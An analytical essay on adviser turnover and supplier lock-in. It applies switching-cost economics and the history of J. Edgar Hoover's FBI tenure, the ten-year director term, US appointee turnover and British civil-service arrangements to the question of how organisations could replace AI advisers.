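# Turnover among human advisers and lock-in to AI advisers

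## How advisers lose their posts and why suppliers are hard to leave

An adviser gives facts, analysis or recommendations to a person in authority, who then decides. Ministers have civil servants for this, company boards have consultants and lawyers, and doctors have colleagues. In the 2020s many of them have also turned to AI systems. A minister who has lost confidence in an economist can fire them in an afternoon, and after a gap a successor takes over the same files and office routines. Suppose instead that the ministry wants to replace an AI system that has summarised its incoming papers for three years. Staff have written hundreds of standing instructions for that system, other software passes documents to it, the morning meeting starts from its summaries, and the junior officials who used to write the summaries have moved to other work. Cancelling the contract may also take only an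 afternoon, but rebuilding the part of the office that worked through the system takes much longer.

An AI adviser is an AI system whose summaries, analysis or recommendations people regularly use to make decisions. The decision-maker is the person or body that receives the advice and has formal authority to decide, and the supplier is the company that provides the system and controls access to it. Suppliers release their systems as a series of model versions, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and replace older versions with newer ones. "Firing the AI" is therefore ambiguous in a way that firing an economist is not, because a decision-maker might be unhappy with one model version, with the supplier, or with relying on AI for that advice at all.

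### How human advisers leave

Dismissal is a decision-maker ending an adviser's appointment before the adviser would otherwise have left. A fixed term is a limit set in advance on how long someone may hold a post or a contract may run. Turnover is the broadest of these terms and covers the replacement of people or systems in a role over time for any reason, including retirement, resignation, death and a change of government.

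Dismissal lets a decision-maker punish bad advice. Much of its effect probably comes from the threat, since an adviser who could lose the job over a careless forecast has a reason to check their forecasts. But the same threat can make advice worse, because a leader can also fire people for unwelcome advice, and advisers notice whether people are fired for that or for being wrong. Dismissed advisers usually leave at short notice, with little time and perhaps little desire to brief a successor, so the office loses whatever they knew but never recorded, such as why a similar plan failed eight years ago.

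A fixed term limits how much power an adviser can accumulate. Over time, advisers gather allies, secrets and a command of detail that a new minister can't match, and they may become too risky to dismiss, as J. Edgar Hoover arguably did in 48 years at the head of the FBI and its forerunner. With a fixed term, advisers leave without anyone having to take that risk, and the office can plan a handover because it knows the date in advance. The drawback is that excellent advisers must leave on the same schedule as poor ones, taking with them any knowledge they haven't passed on.

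Ordinary turnover brings in fresh judgment, because newcomers have no past recommendations of their own to defend. It also drains knowledge, gradually enough that the loss is easy to miss. The audit office of the US Congress found an example when it studied federal agencies that had replaced one manufacturer's computers with another's (GAO, 1980). The agencies had to translate or rewrite their programs, a job known as conversion, which any one site might do only once in eight years. By the next conversion, the staff who had managed the last one might have left, and there might be no proper record of what it had cost. Every site in the study underestimated both the time and the money needed. Staff turnover can therefore make a machine harder to replace, because the people who know what replacing it involves keep leaving.

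### Switching costs and lock-in

Economists have a well-developed theory of why customers stay with suppliers they would not choose if they were starting again. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) explains that a buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. The investment can be equipment or the hours people spent learning to use software. For advisers, it is useful to define switching costs slightly more broadly, as everything a user must spend or lose to change suppliers, including time and skill.

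A user is locked in when switching costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, reserves the term for costs so large that changing supplier is "virtually unthinkable". That seems too strict. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) write in their survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that lock-in "is seldom absolute", and in most of the interesting cases the user could bear the switching costs and leave, but doesn't.

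Much of the price of changing supplier never appears on an invoice. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate by the economist Shum that households changing their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing software, unlike changing cereal, requires retraining. Varian mentions a study in which the full cost of installing a business-management system, including infrastructure, consultants and retraining, was eleven times the price of the software. That figure is for installing a system, but a user who changes supplier has to pay much of it again.

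The rule that follows is simple. A user leaves only when the expected gain from leaving exceeds the switching cost. Say that a rival's system would be worth *g* dollars a year more to an agency, that the agency looks *T* years ahead, and that switching costs *S*. Ignoring discounting, so that a dollar in the third year counts the same as a dollar today, the agency gains by leaving only if

*g* × *T* > *S*

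When *gT* is less than *S*, the present supplier can let its terms worsen by up to *S* − *gT* before leaving becomes worthwhile.

In an invented example, a rival supplier would be worth $1.5 million a year more to an agency over three years, but switching would cost $6 million. The agency would gain only $4.5 million by moving, so it stays even though it knows the rival is better. The $1.5 million difference lets the present supplier worsen its terms by $0.5 million a year before the agency would benefit from leaving. Worse terms could mean a higher price, slower answers, tighter limits on use or lower-quality advice.

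Whether the agency should switch depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Over five years the same rival is worth $7.5 million more, which exceeds the $6 million cost of switching, so the agency should switch. An agency head who has two years left in office and cares only about those years sees a gain of just $3 million for the same cost. So frequent turnover at the top, which is supposed to bring in fresh judgment, may also produce leaders who put up with a poor supplier because their successors would get most of the benefit of replacing it.

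Staying with a supplier can be the better choice. When GAO added realistic conversion costs to the six purchases it had examined, it found that two of the agencies would have been better off keeping their old manufacturer. Better estimates across the six could have saved about $5.1 million. In one case the new manufacturer was still cheaper after conversion costs were included. In the other three the agency could not have stayed, because the old manufacturer had declined to bid, had stopped making computers or had been disqualified. In 1977 GAO had estimated that conversions cost the federal government more than $450 million a year.

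### Who pays for lock-in, and when

In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to a future price. Serving the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and switching firms costs the customer *s*. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer charges just under *c*₂ + *s*. Its rival offers *c*₂ but makes no sale, because the customer would also have to pay *s* to switch. Both firms expect this, so in the first period they compete for the customer until the price falls to *c*₁ − *s*. The customer therefore pays less than cost in the first period and more than cost in the second, for a total of *c*₁ + *c*₂, the same as if switching were free.

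Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, reach much the same result for a service that runs indefinitely, using internet providers as their example. To attract customers, a new provider has to offer a first-month discount equal to the switching cost, *s*. It recovers the discount through a permanent markup of *s* × *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the interest rate per billing period. For the agency with the $6 million switching cost, with yearly billing and 5 percent interest, the markup is about $286,000 a year for as long as the contract lasts.

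There are good reasons to doubt that early discounts make lock-in nearly harmless by compensating customers in advance. Klemperer reports that in most theoretical models switching costs raise suppliers' profits and leave society worse off, though he admits that there is little convincing evidence from real markets and that the laboratory evidence is limited. Farrell and Klemperer add that the early discount fairly compensates for the later markup only if the same buyer receives one and pays the other. In a government office, one official may well sign the cheap introductory contract and take the credit, leaving a successor to negotiate the renewal.

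Showing that these costs affect purchases is harder than the theory suggests, because satisfied customers also come back. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, examines mainframe purchases by US agencies between 1972 and 1983 and concedes that nobody can measure the degree of lock-in directly. Agencies tended to buy again from the maker they already used. Surveys found that about 90 percent of IBM's private customers stayed loyal. Puzzlingly, its government customers left much more often, and many people blamed hostility to IBM in Congress.

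Greenstein traced much of the difference to compatibility. Agencies with very old IBM machines had few compatible IBM machines to upgrade to, so they faced a conversion even if they stayed with IBM. This reduced IBM's advantage over its rivals. Agencies that could move to a compatible IBM machine chose IBM about as often as other makers' customers chose those makers again. Customers of an AI supplier likewise ought to have less reason to stay if its new model version requires as much rework as a competitor's product.

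### What makes an AI adviser costly to replace

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, trace switching costs in AI to the workflows, prompt libraries and other software that an organisation builds around a model, and to fine-tuning, which is further training of the model for the organisation's own purposes. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, make a similar point about applications built around one model's quirks, which may be expensive to move to another supplier. Neither work puts a figure on the cost. For an AI adviser in particular, the likely sources are these:

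- Staff write prompts (instructions to the model) and automated workflows that suit one system, and must rewrite and retest them for another.
- The system may hold a stored memory of past cases and preferences that the user cannot export in a form a competitor's system can read.
- An office that handles confidential material may need a new security approval before a different system can touch its files.
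- Staff habits form around one system, including a sense of which answers need checking, and that sense can mislead them about a system with different errors.
- People who have stopped doing a task themselves may lose the human skill they would need to take it back.

Singh (2000), in *Achieving Customer Lock-In*, goes through Shapiro and Varian's types of lock-in and observes that the cost of breaking a contract falls as the contract nears its end, while the costs of retraining staff and converting data tend to rise with use. When a three-year contract for an AI adviser expires, then, the customer's legal obligation ends, but its practical dependence may be at its highest. An official who cannot serve another term has to leave when the current one ends, whereas a supplier can bid again with the advantage of three years of the customer's prompts and habits.

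Users have some control over how dependent they become. Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, found that everyday decisions about programming and maintenance affected what computer users would later have to pay to switch, and that far-sighted users knew this. Similar precautions with an AI adviser might include keeping prompts in the office's own files or having staff do some of the work by hand every month. These precautions cost money now and help only if the office someday wants to leave, so a busy office may skip them.

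### Three levels of dismissal

A decision-maker can dismiss an AI adviser at three levels, which differ in how much of the old arrangement survives.

The shallowest kind of replacement is a version change, in which the user moves to another model version from the same supplier. The contract, the security approval and most of the connections to other software may well survive, though prompts may need retesting. A version change may be enough if one version gave bad advice, but it doesn't reduce the supplier's power, since the same company still controls access and gets paid. The supplier can also impose a version change by removing a version from use, which is called a model retirement. In that case, the decision-maker has not dismissed anyone.

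Changing suppliers goes deeper, because the user stops depending on one company and starts depending on another. The Pentagon set out to do this in 2026 when it removed Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. This level of change most resembles firing a person for bad advice, because the old supplier loses money and so had a reason to prevent it. Most of the costs listed above arise at this level. Afterwards, the office still relies on AI for that kind of advice.

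At the deepest level, the office stops using an AI adviser for the task and gives the work back to people. This is possible only if it still has, or can hire, people who know how to do it. The loss of human skill matters most at this level, whereas an office that moves from one AI system to another may never notice that its own analysts can no longer do the analysis.

Customers who stay can still complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman used "exit" for leaving and "voice" for complaining from within to improve things. Voice tends to carry more weight when the person complaining can credibly threaten to leave.

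Burnat and Davidson's model shows one way lock-in could weaken both a customer's monitoring of an AI system and the supplier's efforts to prevent harm. Evidence of harm is useful to the customer only if it can act on it, such as by leaving or winning compensation. High switching costs limit that recourse, so the customer monitors less, the supplier faces less risk of a penalty, and the supplier spends less on preventing harm. In their worked example, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 on the model's scale roughly triples the monitoring and lowers the probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits to the lower switching cost reduces the probability of harm to zero, with no monitoring by the customer. Burnat and Davidson chose the example's values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real contracts, so the direction of the effects means more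 than their size.

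## J. Edgar Hoover and the ten-year limit on FBI directors

Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone chose Hoover in 1924 to run the small Justice Department investigative bureau that later became the FBI. The director was then a bureau chief, and the attorney general could appoint or remove him without anyone else's approval, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974). No attorney general ever removed Hoover, who served under eight presidents, four from each party, until he died in May 1972.

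The only limit on Hoover's tenure was the mandatory retirement age for federal employees, which a president could waive by signing an order. The age was then 70, and Hoover would reach it in January 1965. At a White House Rose Garden ceremony in May 1964, President Lyndon Johnson called Hoover a close friend of almost 30 years and announced that he had just exempted him from the rule (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Honoring J. Edgar Hoover on His 40th Anniversary as Director*). In *Executive Order 11154*, Johnson (1964) gave no reason beyond the public interest and set no end date. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, President Richard Nixon later waived the retirement age as well.

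### What protected Hoover

Hoover was very popular for most of his career. In Gallup polls between 1949 and 1953, only about 2 percent of Americans strongly disapproved of him, according to The Spectator's *Hoover damned*. The historian Beverly Gage, who wrote the biography *G-Man*, thinks this support explains his long tenure better than blackmail does. In *The paradoxical life of J. Edgar Hoover, with Beverly Gage*, an interview with Kabaservice (2022), she said Hoover had a large political following in Congress, in the White House and among ordinary voters.

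Ronald Kessler, who wrote *The Secrets of the FBI*, insisted in a reply to Gage in the Washington Times (2022) that Hoover did use secret files to guarantee his job. The Claremont Review of Books sides with Gage and argues that presidents kept Hoover because they depended on him rather than because they feared him.

Dependence and fear are harder to separate than this argument implies. Presidents asked Hoover for things they could not ask for openly. Harry Truman, for instance, had him wiretap a White House aide, as The Spectator recounts. Such a favour made Hoover more useful to the president and also gave him information the president would not want published.

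In the autumn of 1971, Nixon tried to remove J. Edgar Hoover as FBI director. Hoover was 76 and napping for hours in his office. In a Gallup poll the year before, half of Americans had said he should retire. Burglars had stolen files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania that exposed a secret campaign to disrupt left-wing and civil-rights groups. According to the account of Gage's book in History News Network's *Beverly Gage on J. Edgar Hoover*, Nixon's advisers wrote a script for a breakfast with Hoover, offering "full honors (medal, dinner etc.)" if he stepped down. The two men talked for almost an hour, but Nixon could not bring himself to use the script.

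Nixon taped his Oval Office meetings, so some of his reasoning survives. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* for 8 October 1971, he discusses Hoover with Attorney General John Mitchell and White House aide John Ehrlichman. All three were worried about records of wiretaps the FBI had placed on journalists and on the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. William Sullivan, a senior FBI official whom Hoover had since forced out, had passed the records to Robert Mardian at the Justice Department, and Hoover was searching for them. Ehrlichman explained that the wiretaps were illegal and that the records gave Hoover leverage over Nixon and Mitchell. If Hoover had kept a copy, Ehrlichman told Nixon, "he'll beat you over the head with it."

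Hoover could also withhold information. Mitchell complained that Hoover had practically cut Mardian off from the FBI, although Mardian worked for the department that was supposed to supervise it.

Still, Nixon and Mitchell both doubted that Hoover would attack them publicly, and much of the conversation was about politics. Nixon expected an uproar if he fired Hoover and did not want to risk one before the 1972 election. Nixon said Hoover had to go "of his own volition", and then predicted that Hoover would stay until he was 100.

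Two and a half weeks later, Nixon had found another reason to wait. A 1968 law required the Senate to confirm the president's choice of Hoover's successor. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office*, Nixon tells Ehrlichman that Hoover would turn his contacts against any nominee, and that senators would call a candidate such as the Justice Department official Patrick Gray a "stooge". Congress had passed the law to gain some control over who became the next director, but it also made it politically harder for a president to remove Hoover.

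Nixon also asked how much anyone could do with the FBI in a year. The agency head with two years left in office faced the same question. Nixon wanted Hoover to announce that he would leave after the election, which would in effect have given Hoover a fixed term and let whoever won choose his successor.

Nixon never managed to remove Hoover, but he did work around him. He thought Hoover was too cautious in pursuing the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, so he set up his own secret team, the "Plumbers", according to History News Network. One of its members, Gordon Liddy, later helped plan the break-in at the Watergate building that led to Nixon's resignation.

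### Why Congress chose a single ten-year term

Hoover's death gave Congress its first chance to use the 1968 law. Nixon made Gray acting director the next day and nominated him for the permanent post in February 1973. The hearings went badly, as Nixon had feared. It emerged that Gray had briefed the White House daily on the FBI's Watergate investigation and had destroyed relevant documents (Kent, Hennessey and Kahn, *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?*, 2017). Nixon withdrew the nomination. Clarence Kelley, a police chief and former FBI agent, became director fourteen months after Hoover's death.

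Congress had now seen one director, Hoover, who was too independent of the people who were supposed to supervise him, and another, Gray, who was too obedient. In its 1974 report, the Senate Judiciary Committee therefore gave its bill the two aims of shielding directors from improper pressure by their superiors and stopping any director from becoming "too independent and unresponsive".

These aims conflict because a director who is harder to remove can more easily ignore a president. The committee looked for a term length that would serve both. It rejected four years because a director who wanted reappointment would try to please the president. Even a seven-year term could end under the president who appointed the director. A ten-year term is longer than the eight years a president can normally serve, so a director would expect to work for at least two presidents and would have less reason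 to become loyal to the first.

William Ruckelshaus, a former acting director, added that a director's policies need time to take hold. Kelley had suggested nine years, so that new directors would seldom take office at the same time as new presidents. The committee replied that deaths and resignations would upset any such timetable.

The bill that the committee approved in 1974 still allowed a second ten-year term. Ruckelshaus favoured this because he thought a director who expected to face the Senate again would behave more carefully. Others objected that twenty years was long enough to build up the kind of power Hoover had, and that directors hoping for a second term would spend the end of their first currying favour. A compromise proposal would have allowed a second term of five years. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Byrd, eventually settled on one term. The Senate passed versions of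 the bill in 1974 and 1975, but the House passed neither, and in 1976 Congress put a single ten-year term into a larger crime bill.

Congress left the president free to dismiss a director at any time, partly for legal reasons. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had upheld the president's power to remove purely executive officials, and the committee thought an FBI director was highly likely to be one. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had let Congress protect the heads of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will. But the committee saw no compelling case for separating the FBI from the Justice Department, and a police force that no elected official can direct is also dangerous.

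The committee relied on the Senate instead. A president who fired a director without good reason would have to ask senators to confirm a replacement, and the committee predicted that the chances of confirmation "would be remote". The committee counted long-running disagreement over law-enforcement policy as a good reason, but not a new president's wish for their "own man".

### How the limit has worked

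Kent and colleagues describe the ten-year term as both a ceiling, which limits how long a director can stay, and a floor, which protects a director from being pushed out early. Seven directors have served and left since Hoover. The dates below, up to Comey's arrival, are from the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2014).

| Director | In office | Years | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
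| Clarence Kelley | 1973–1978 | 4.6 | Retired |
| William Webster | 1978–1987 | 9.2 | Left to run the CIA |
| William Sessions | 1987–1993 | 5.7 | Bill Clinton dismissed him |
| Louis Freeh | 1993–2001 | 7.8 | Resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 2001–2013 | 12 | Extended term ran out |
| James Comey | 2013–2017 | 3.7 | Donald Trump dismissed him |
| Christopher Wray | 2017–2025 | 7.5 | Resigned after Trump chose a successor |

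No director since Hoover has come close to his 48 years, but the ten-year limit has been tested only once. Six of the seven directors subject to it left before their ten years were up, and when Mueller reached ten years, Congress gave him two more.

In May 2011 President Barack Obama asked Congress to keep Mueller on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Bill to Extend the Term of the Incumbent Director* (2011) gives continuity as the reason. The leadership of the Defense Department and the CIA was changing, US forces had just killed Osama bin Laden, and the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks was approaching. Comey, then a former deputy attorney general, testified that "something is always lost in a transition" and that this was a potentially dangerous time for one.

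Johnson had said much the same about Hoover, but this time the president could not act alone. Some senators doubted that Congress could constitutionally lengthen a sitting official's term. Senator Tom Coburn proposed a separate two-year term, which would require Mueller to be nominated and confirmed again, and both chambers agreed. The Senate confirmed him by 100 votes to 0, eleven weeks after Obama's request. I would count that as a partial success for the ten-year limit, since the extension was public, had an end date and needed the consent of people who did not work for the president. The committee called it a one-time exception, though a future Congress could make another.

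The law has protected directors from early removal less reliably than it has limited their tenure. For a long time, presidents by custom kept the directors their predecessors had appointed. Ronald Reagan kept Jimmy Carter's appointee, Obama kept George W. Bush's, and Joe Biden kept Trump's. Even the first dismissal was close to what the committee had in mind. A Justice Department inquiry that began under the previous president found that Sessions had misused FBI resources for personal gain, and Clinton fired him after he refused to resign. Some members of Congress questioned the decision, but Clinton nominated Freeh the next day and the Senate confirmed him within three weeks.

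Comey's dismissal in May 2017 was much harder to reconcile with the committee's report. The FBI was then investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. Kent and colleagues recount that Trump admitted he had that investigation in mind when he fired Comey, who had reportedly refused a request to drop an inquiry into Trump's former national security adviser. The Senate nevertheless confirmed Wray, who took office less than three months after the dismissal. The committee had overestimated Senate confirmation as a safeguard. Senators can reject a nominee, but doing so does not reinstate the old director and leaves the FBI without a confirmed head.

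Wray had about three years left in his term when Trump announced in late 2024 that he would nominate Kash Patel to replace him (Fortune, 2024). Wray resigned before Trump returned to office, and Patel took over in February 2025. The committee had expected presidents to justify removing a director mid-term, but a president has no removal to justify if the director resigns.

Patel was still director in late November 2026, but the officials just below him kept changing. *Kash Patel's FBI loses another top official* (Walker, 2026) reported that co-deputy director Andrew Bailey had resigned after just over a year. In November, *Keystone Kash’s Deputy Flees After Public Humiliation* (Verbalaitis, 2026) reported that a third deputy was expected to leave. Patel's ten years would run until February 2035, so whoever becomes president in 2029 will have to decide whether to keep him.

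Congress probably could no longer protect the FBI director from dismissal by making the FBI an independent agency, an idea Byrd had raised in the 1970s. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired a Federal Trade Commission member without cause, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

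### How far an AI adviser resembles Hoover

An official with a poor AI adviser would face a dilemma like Nixon's. He had the authority to remove Hoover, but the trouble would have come at once and most of the benefit later, perhaps to someone else. Limits on an AI system's use would probably be waived too, as Hoover's mandatory retirement was. When a limit comes due, the office will probably be busy and the system will be useful, and the person asking for an extension may be the one who relies on it most. Mueller's extension suggests that someone outside the office should have to agree.

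The wiretap records are a looser parallel. Hoover's leverage depended partly on who had the copies, and Nixon's aides reduced it by moving them to a White House safe. An AI supplier that stores three years of a ministry's prompts also has a record of the ministry's worries and unfinished plans. Officials could feel uneasy about parting with the supplier on bad terms even if it never threatened anyone.

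Hoover was much more than an adviser. He ran an agency that had almost 5,000 agents by 1945, and he could order investigations as well as report on them. He also badly wanted to keep his job. An AI adviser that only summarises papers and recommends options has no agents to command, and an office can come to depend on it without anyone intending that. The supplier wants to keep the contract, but the customer stays mostly because of switching costs.

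This difference matters most when the adviser leaves. Hoover was powerful, but Gray could take over within a day because the agents, files and procedures were still there. An office that has built its procedures around an AI system may have no interim replacement for it.

A fixed term would still make an adviser easier to replace. Nixon and his aides spent months looking for a way to remove Hoover without humiliating him, and at one point considered asking a friendly journalist to write that great baseball players retire at their peak. With an end date, nobody would have needed to persuade Hoover or prove that he had failed. With an AI system, the officials who bought it are the ones who might be embarrassed, and an expiry date would let them replace it without admitting a mistake. The date would not ensure that anyone was ready to take over the work. The FBI had career staff who could do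 so, but an office with an AI adviser would have to keep such people deliberately.

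## When leaders change and their advisers stay

The FBI could carry on the morning after Hoover died because everyone below him was still at work. Governments differ greatly in how many people they keep when the leader changes. A new US president replaces the upper layers of every department, while a new British prime minister brings in ministers and a small group of political advisers and keeps nearly everyone else. An AI adviser that kept its memory from one leader to the next would be more like a British official than an American appointee, and experience with both gives some idea of who would benefit from such an adviser.

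### Appointees who leave with the president

U.S. presidents can fill roughly 4,000 federal posts with political appointees, and more than 1,300 of these need Senate confirmation, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *FAQs* (2025). The Partnership, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, reports in *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* that most countries have between a few dozen and a few hundred such posts. Appointees expect to leave when their president does, so a new president seldom has to fire a predecessor's advisers. The new appointees often know little about the place they are joining. In each of the last three administrations, about 70 percent of the early appointees who didn't need Senate confirmation had never worked for the federal government.

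The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* reports that on 31 July 2026 Donald Trump had 2,928 appointees in the two main categories that need no Senate vote, the most in at least 40 years. Some are Schedule C appointees, whose jobs range from junior assistant to chief of staff. The rest hold political posts in the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below the top appointees. Many of these appointees leave long before the president does.

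| Administration | Departures in first 18 months | Share of appointees who had left |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 426 | 20.4% |
| Trump, first term | 592 | 28.3% |
| Biden | 432 | 18.4% |
| Trump, second term | 934 | 24.6% |

Departures have risen partly because Trump appointed so many people, and the share who have left is lower than in his first term. The short stays are more striking, since 419 of the 934 who left had less than a year of federal service, including 236 with six months or less. Senate-confirmed officials have also had short stays, and the Partnership's *Quiet Chaos* reports that 30 percent of those who left had waited longer for confirmation than they spent in the job.

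Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) reports that 37 percent of the senior White House staff and three of the 15 department heads in the cabinet had turned over by 17 June 2026. An administration official criticised the measure in April, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* (2026) reported an earlier count of 22 people out of 68. According to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second term staffing record*, the measure treats a promotion as a departure, so it overstates the loss of knowledge when the promoted aide still works nearby. But it counts each post only once, so it misses any later departures from the same post. Semafor's *Trump's White House inner circle is shrinking* reports that more of the president's closest advisers left or prepared to leave over the summer.

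Career officials usually make up for some of this because they stay through changes of president and can tell a new appointee what the department has already tried. But the number of career members of the Senior Executive Service fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, so newcomers have fewer people to ask. The Partnership for Public Service also cites research in which programmes led by appointees performed worse than those led by career officials. The Partnership wants Congress to cap the number of appointees, which is a reason to trust its choice of research less than its counts.

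### British officials who serve whoever wins

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a British government department. Permanent secretaries advise the minister and manage the department, and they must serve a minister of any party. But according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the prime minister makes the final choice from a list of candidates the selection process has found suitable.

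The title "permanent secretary" is misleading, because the posts have had fixed terms since 2014. A minister told Parliament that the term is five years, in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Permanent Secretaries* (2025). According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, most permanent secretaries are permanent employees of the civil service, and only the posting has a time limit, which the prime minister and the relevant minister can agree to extend. An official can therefore leave the post on schedule and keep working for the government. That softens the main drawback of a fixed term, because the government may keep the official's knowledge even if the department loses it.

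A change of government still brings turnover at the top of the civil service. One year after Labour won power in July 2024, only 11 of the 21 permanent secretaries Keir Starmer inherited were in the same role, Markson reported in Civil Service World. Seven had left government and three had moved to other jobs within it. That is a lot of movement for a permanent service, but it was spread over a year, and Starmer never lost all 21 at once.

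Prime ministers can also force out an official they have lost confidence in. Chris Wormald, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, left in February 2026 after about a year. Officially he left by mutual agreement, but *Tension at the top of government is not uncommon* (Davis, 2026) calls it a firing and notes that no cabinet secretary had served a shorter time. The previous shortest tenure was that of Mark Sedwill, whom Boris Johnson's government removed in 2020 after two years. Starmer's government later sacked Olly Robbins, the permanent secretary at the Foreign Office (Bryer, 2026, *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn’t gone to plan*). By August, Andy Burnham was prime minister and had inherited the rest of Starmer's officials.

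### Career officials whom a president can fire at will

The United States has begun to mix the two arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 career employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. According to the rule quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the category covers posts "not normally subject to change as a result of a Presidential transition". So these officials would ordinarily stay from one president to the next, but any president could fire them at will, without the notice and appeal rights that other career staff have.

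Trump first tried this in 2020 under the name Schedule F, and Joe Biden revoked it. The new rule from OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, took effect on 9 March 2026, and the June order listed the affected jobs in a 229-page appendix. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 4,800 positions in the appendix, some with several holders. The administration had earlier expected to move about 50,000 people. The listed jobs are mostly senior and supervisory, but they include epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The list covers 137 positions at the White House budget office, which had 518 employees, and 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which had more than 74,000.

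Bednar suspects that the administration started small to improve its chances in court and will add more jobs if it wins. The lawsuits appear to be undecided. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the order, argues that the order strips career staff of protections Congress gave them. Courts have meanwhile considered a broader claim, that Article II of the Constitution lets the president fire career staff whatever the civil-service laws say. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim in October (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge challenge a similar firing (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Neither case decides whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful. The administration defends the schedule mainly by arguing that civil-service law itself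 lets the president exempt some jobs.

Supporters of the order think voters should be able to change what the government does by electing a new president, which is hard if the president can't remove officials who obstruct the new policy. But the order could make advice worse because it covers people whose job is to tell the president's appointees things they may not want to hear. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026), it lets the president fire staff who fail to "implement and advocate for his policies". A budget analyst who expects to still need the job under the next president has to guess which forecasts won't get them fired by either one.

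### What happens to the files

When a president leaves, the White House loses its files as well as its staff. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the official records of a president and the president's staff belong to the United States, and the National Archives takes custody of them on the day the president's term ends. A new president can ask the Archives for a predecessor's records if current business requires them and the information isn't available elsewhere. The knowledge survives in the archive, but the new staff have to know a record exists before they can ask for it. Ordinary government departments come under a different records law and keep their working files.

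The Trump administration's Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional in a memorandum, and historians sued (American Historical Association, *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*). In May 2026 a federal judge ordered officials to keep following the Act and to preserve work messages, including those sent on the app Signal (CREW, *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). The administration argues that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, Carrie Johnson reported before an appeal hearing in October (*Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). The appeals judges questioned that argument sharply, according to Hallas (*Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, 2026). If the administration wins, a departing president could take the papers home, and the next president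 would have no right to see them.

Britain does almost the opposite. The files stay in the department, where officials can see them, but under a convention set out in the Cabinet Manual (2011), ministers do not normally see the papers of a previous government of a different party. A permanent secretary may therefore know what the last minister asked, what officials replied and why the plan did not go ahead, and has discretion over how much of this to tell the new minister. The convention protects candour, since ministers would ask fewer awkward questions if they expected their opponents to read them, but it also makes new ministers more dependent on their officials.

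### What happened when legislators had to leave

Some American states have limited how long their legislators can serve, but not how long the people who inform them can stay. Twenty-one states adopted these limits between 1990 and 1994, and courts and legislatures later undid them in six. The most common limit in the remaining fifteen is eight years in each chamber, according to *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011). In 1998, 60 percent of the members of Michigan's lower house were new. Governors' offices, state agencies and lobbying firms still employed people who had been there for years.

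*The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states that compared answers from states with and without term limits. The limits had almost no effect on the demographic background or ideology of the people who won office. But governors and the bureaucracy gained power over legislation, while majority-party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Legislators under term limits also reported paying less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. Carey and colleagues call this a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who thought representatives should follow their own judgment.

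The shift in priorities is the less certain of these results, because it depends on legislators' descriptions of themselves. Niemi and Rulison mention a study of actual votes that found no sign that term-limited members represented their districts less faithfully. They also quote a later conclusion that such members know less about the issues and spend *less* time on statewide needs. The states with limits also differ from the others in ways that no survey can correct for, since most of them adopted the limits by popular vote and many states don't allow such votes.

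The finding about governors and agencies is better supported because people in different positions agree on it. Lobbyists in five term-limited states, surveyed for *On the Outside Looking In* (2001), were also in strong agreement that influence had moved from the legislature toward the governor, administrative agencies and interest groups. Their views on how term limits had changed the legislature's internal workings varied much more from state to state.

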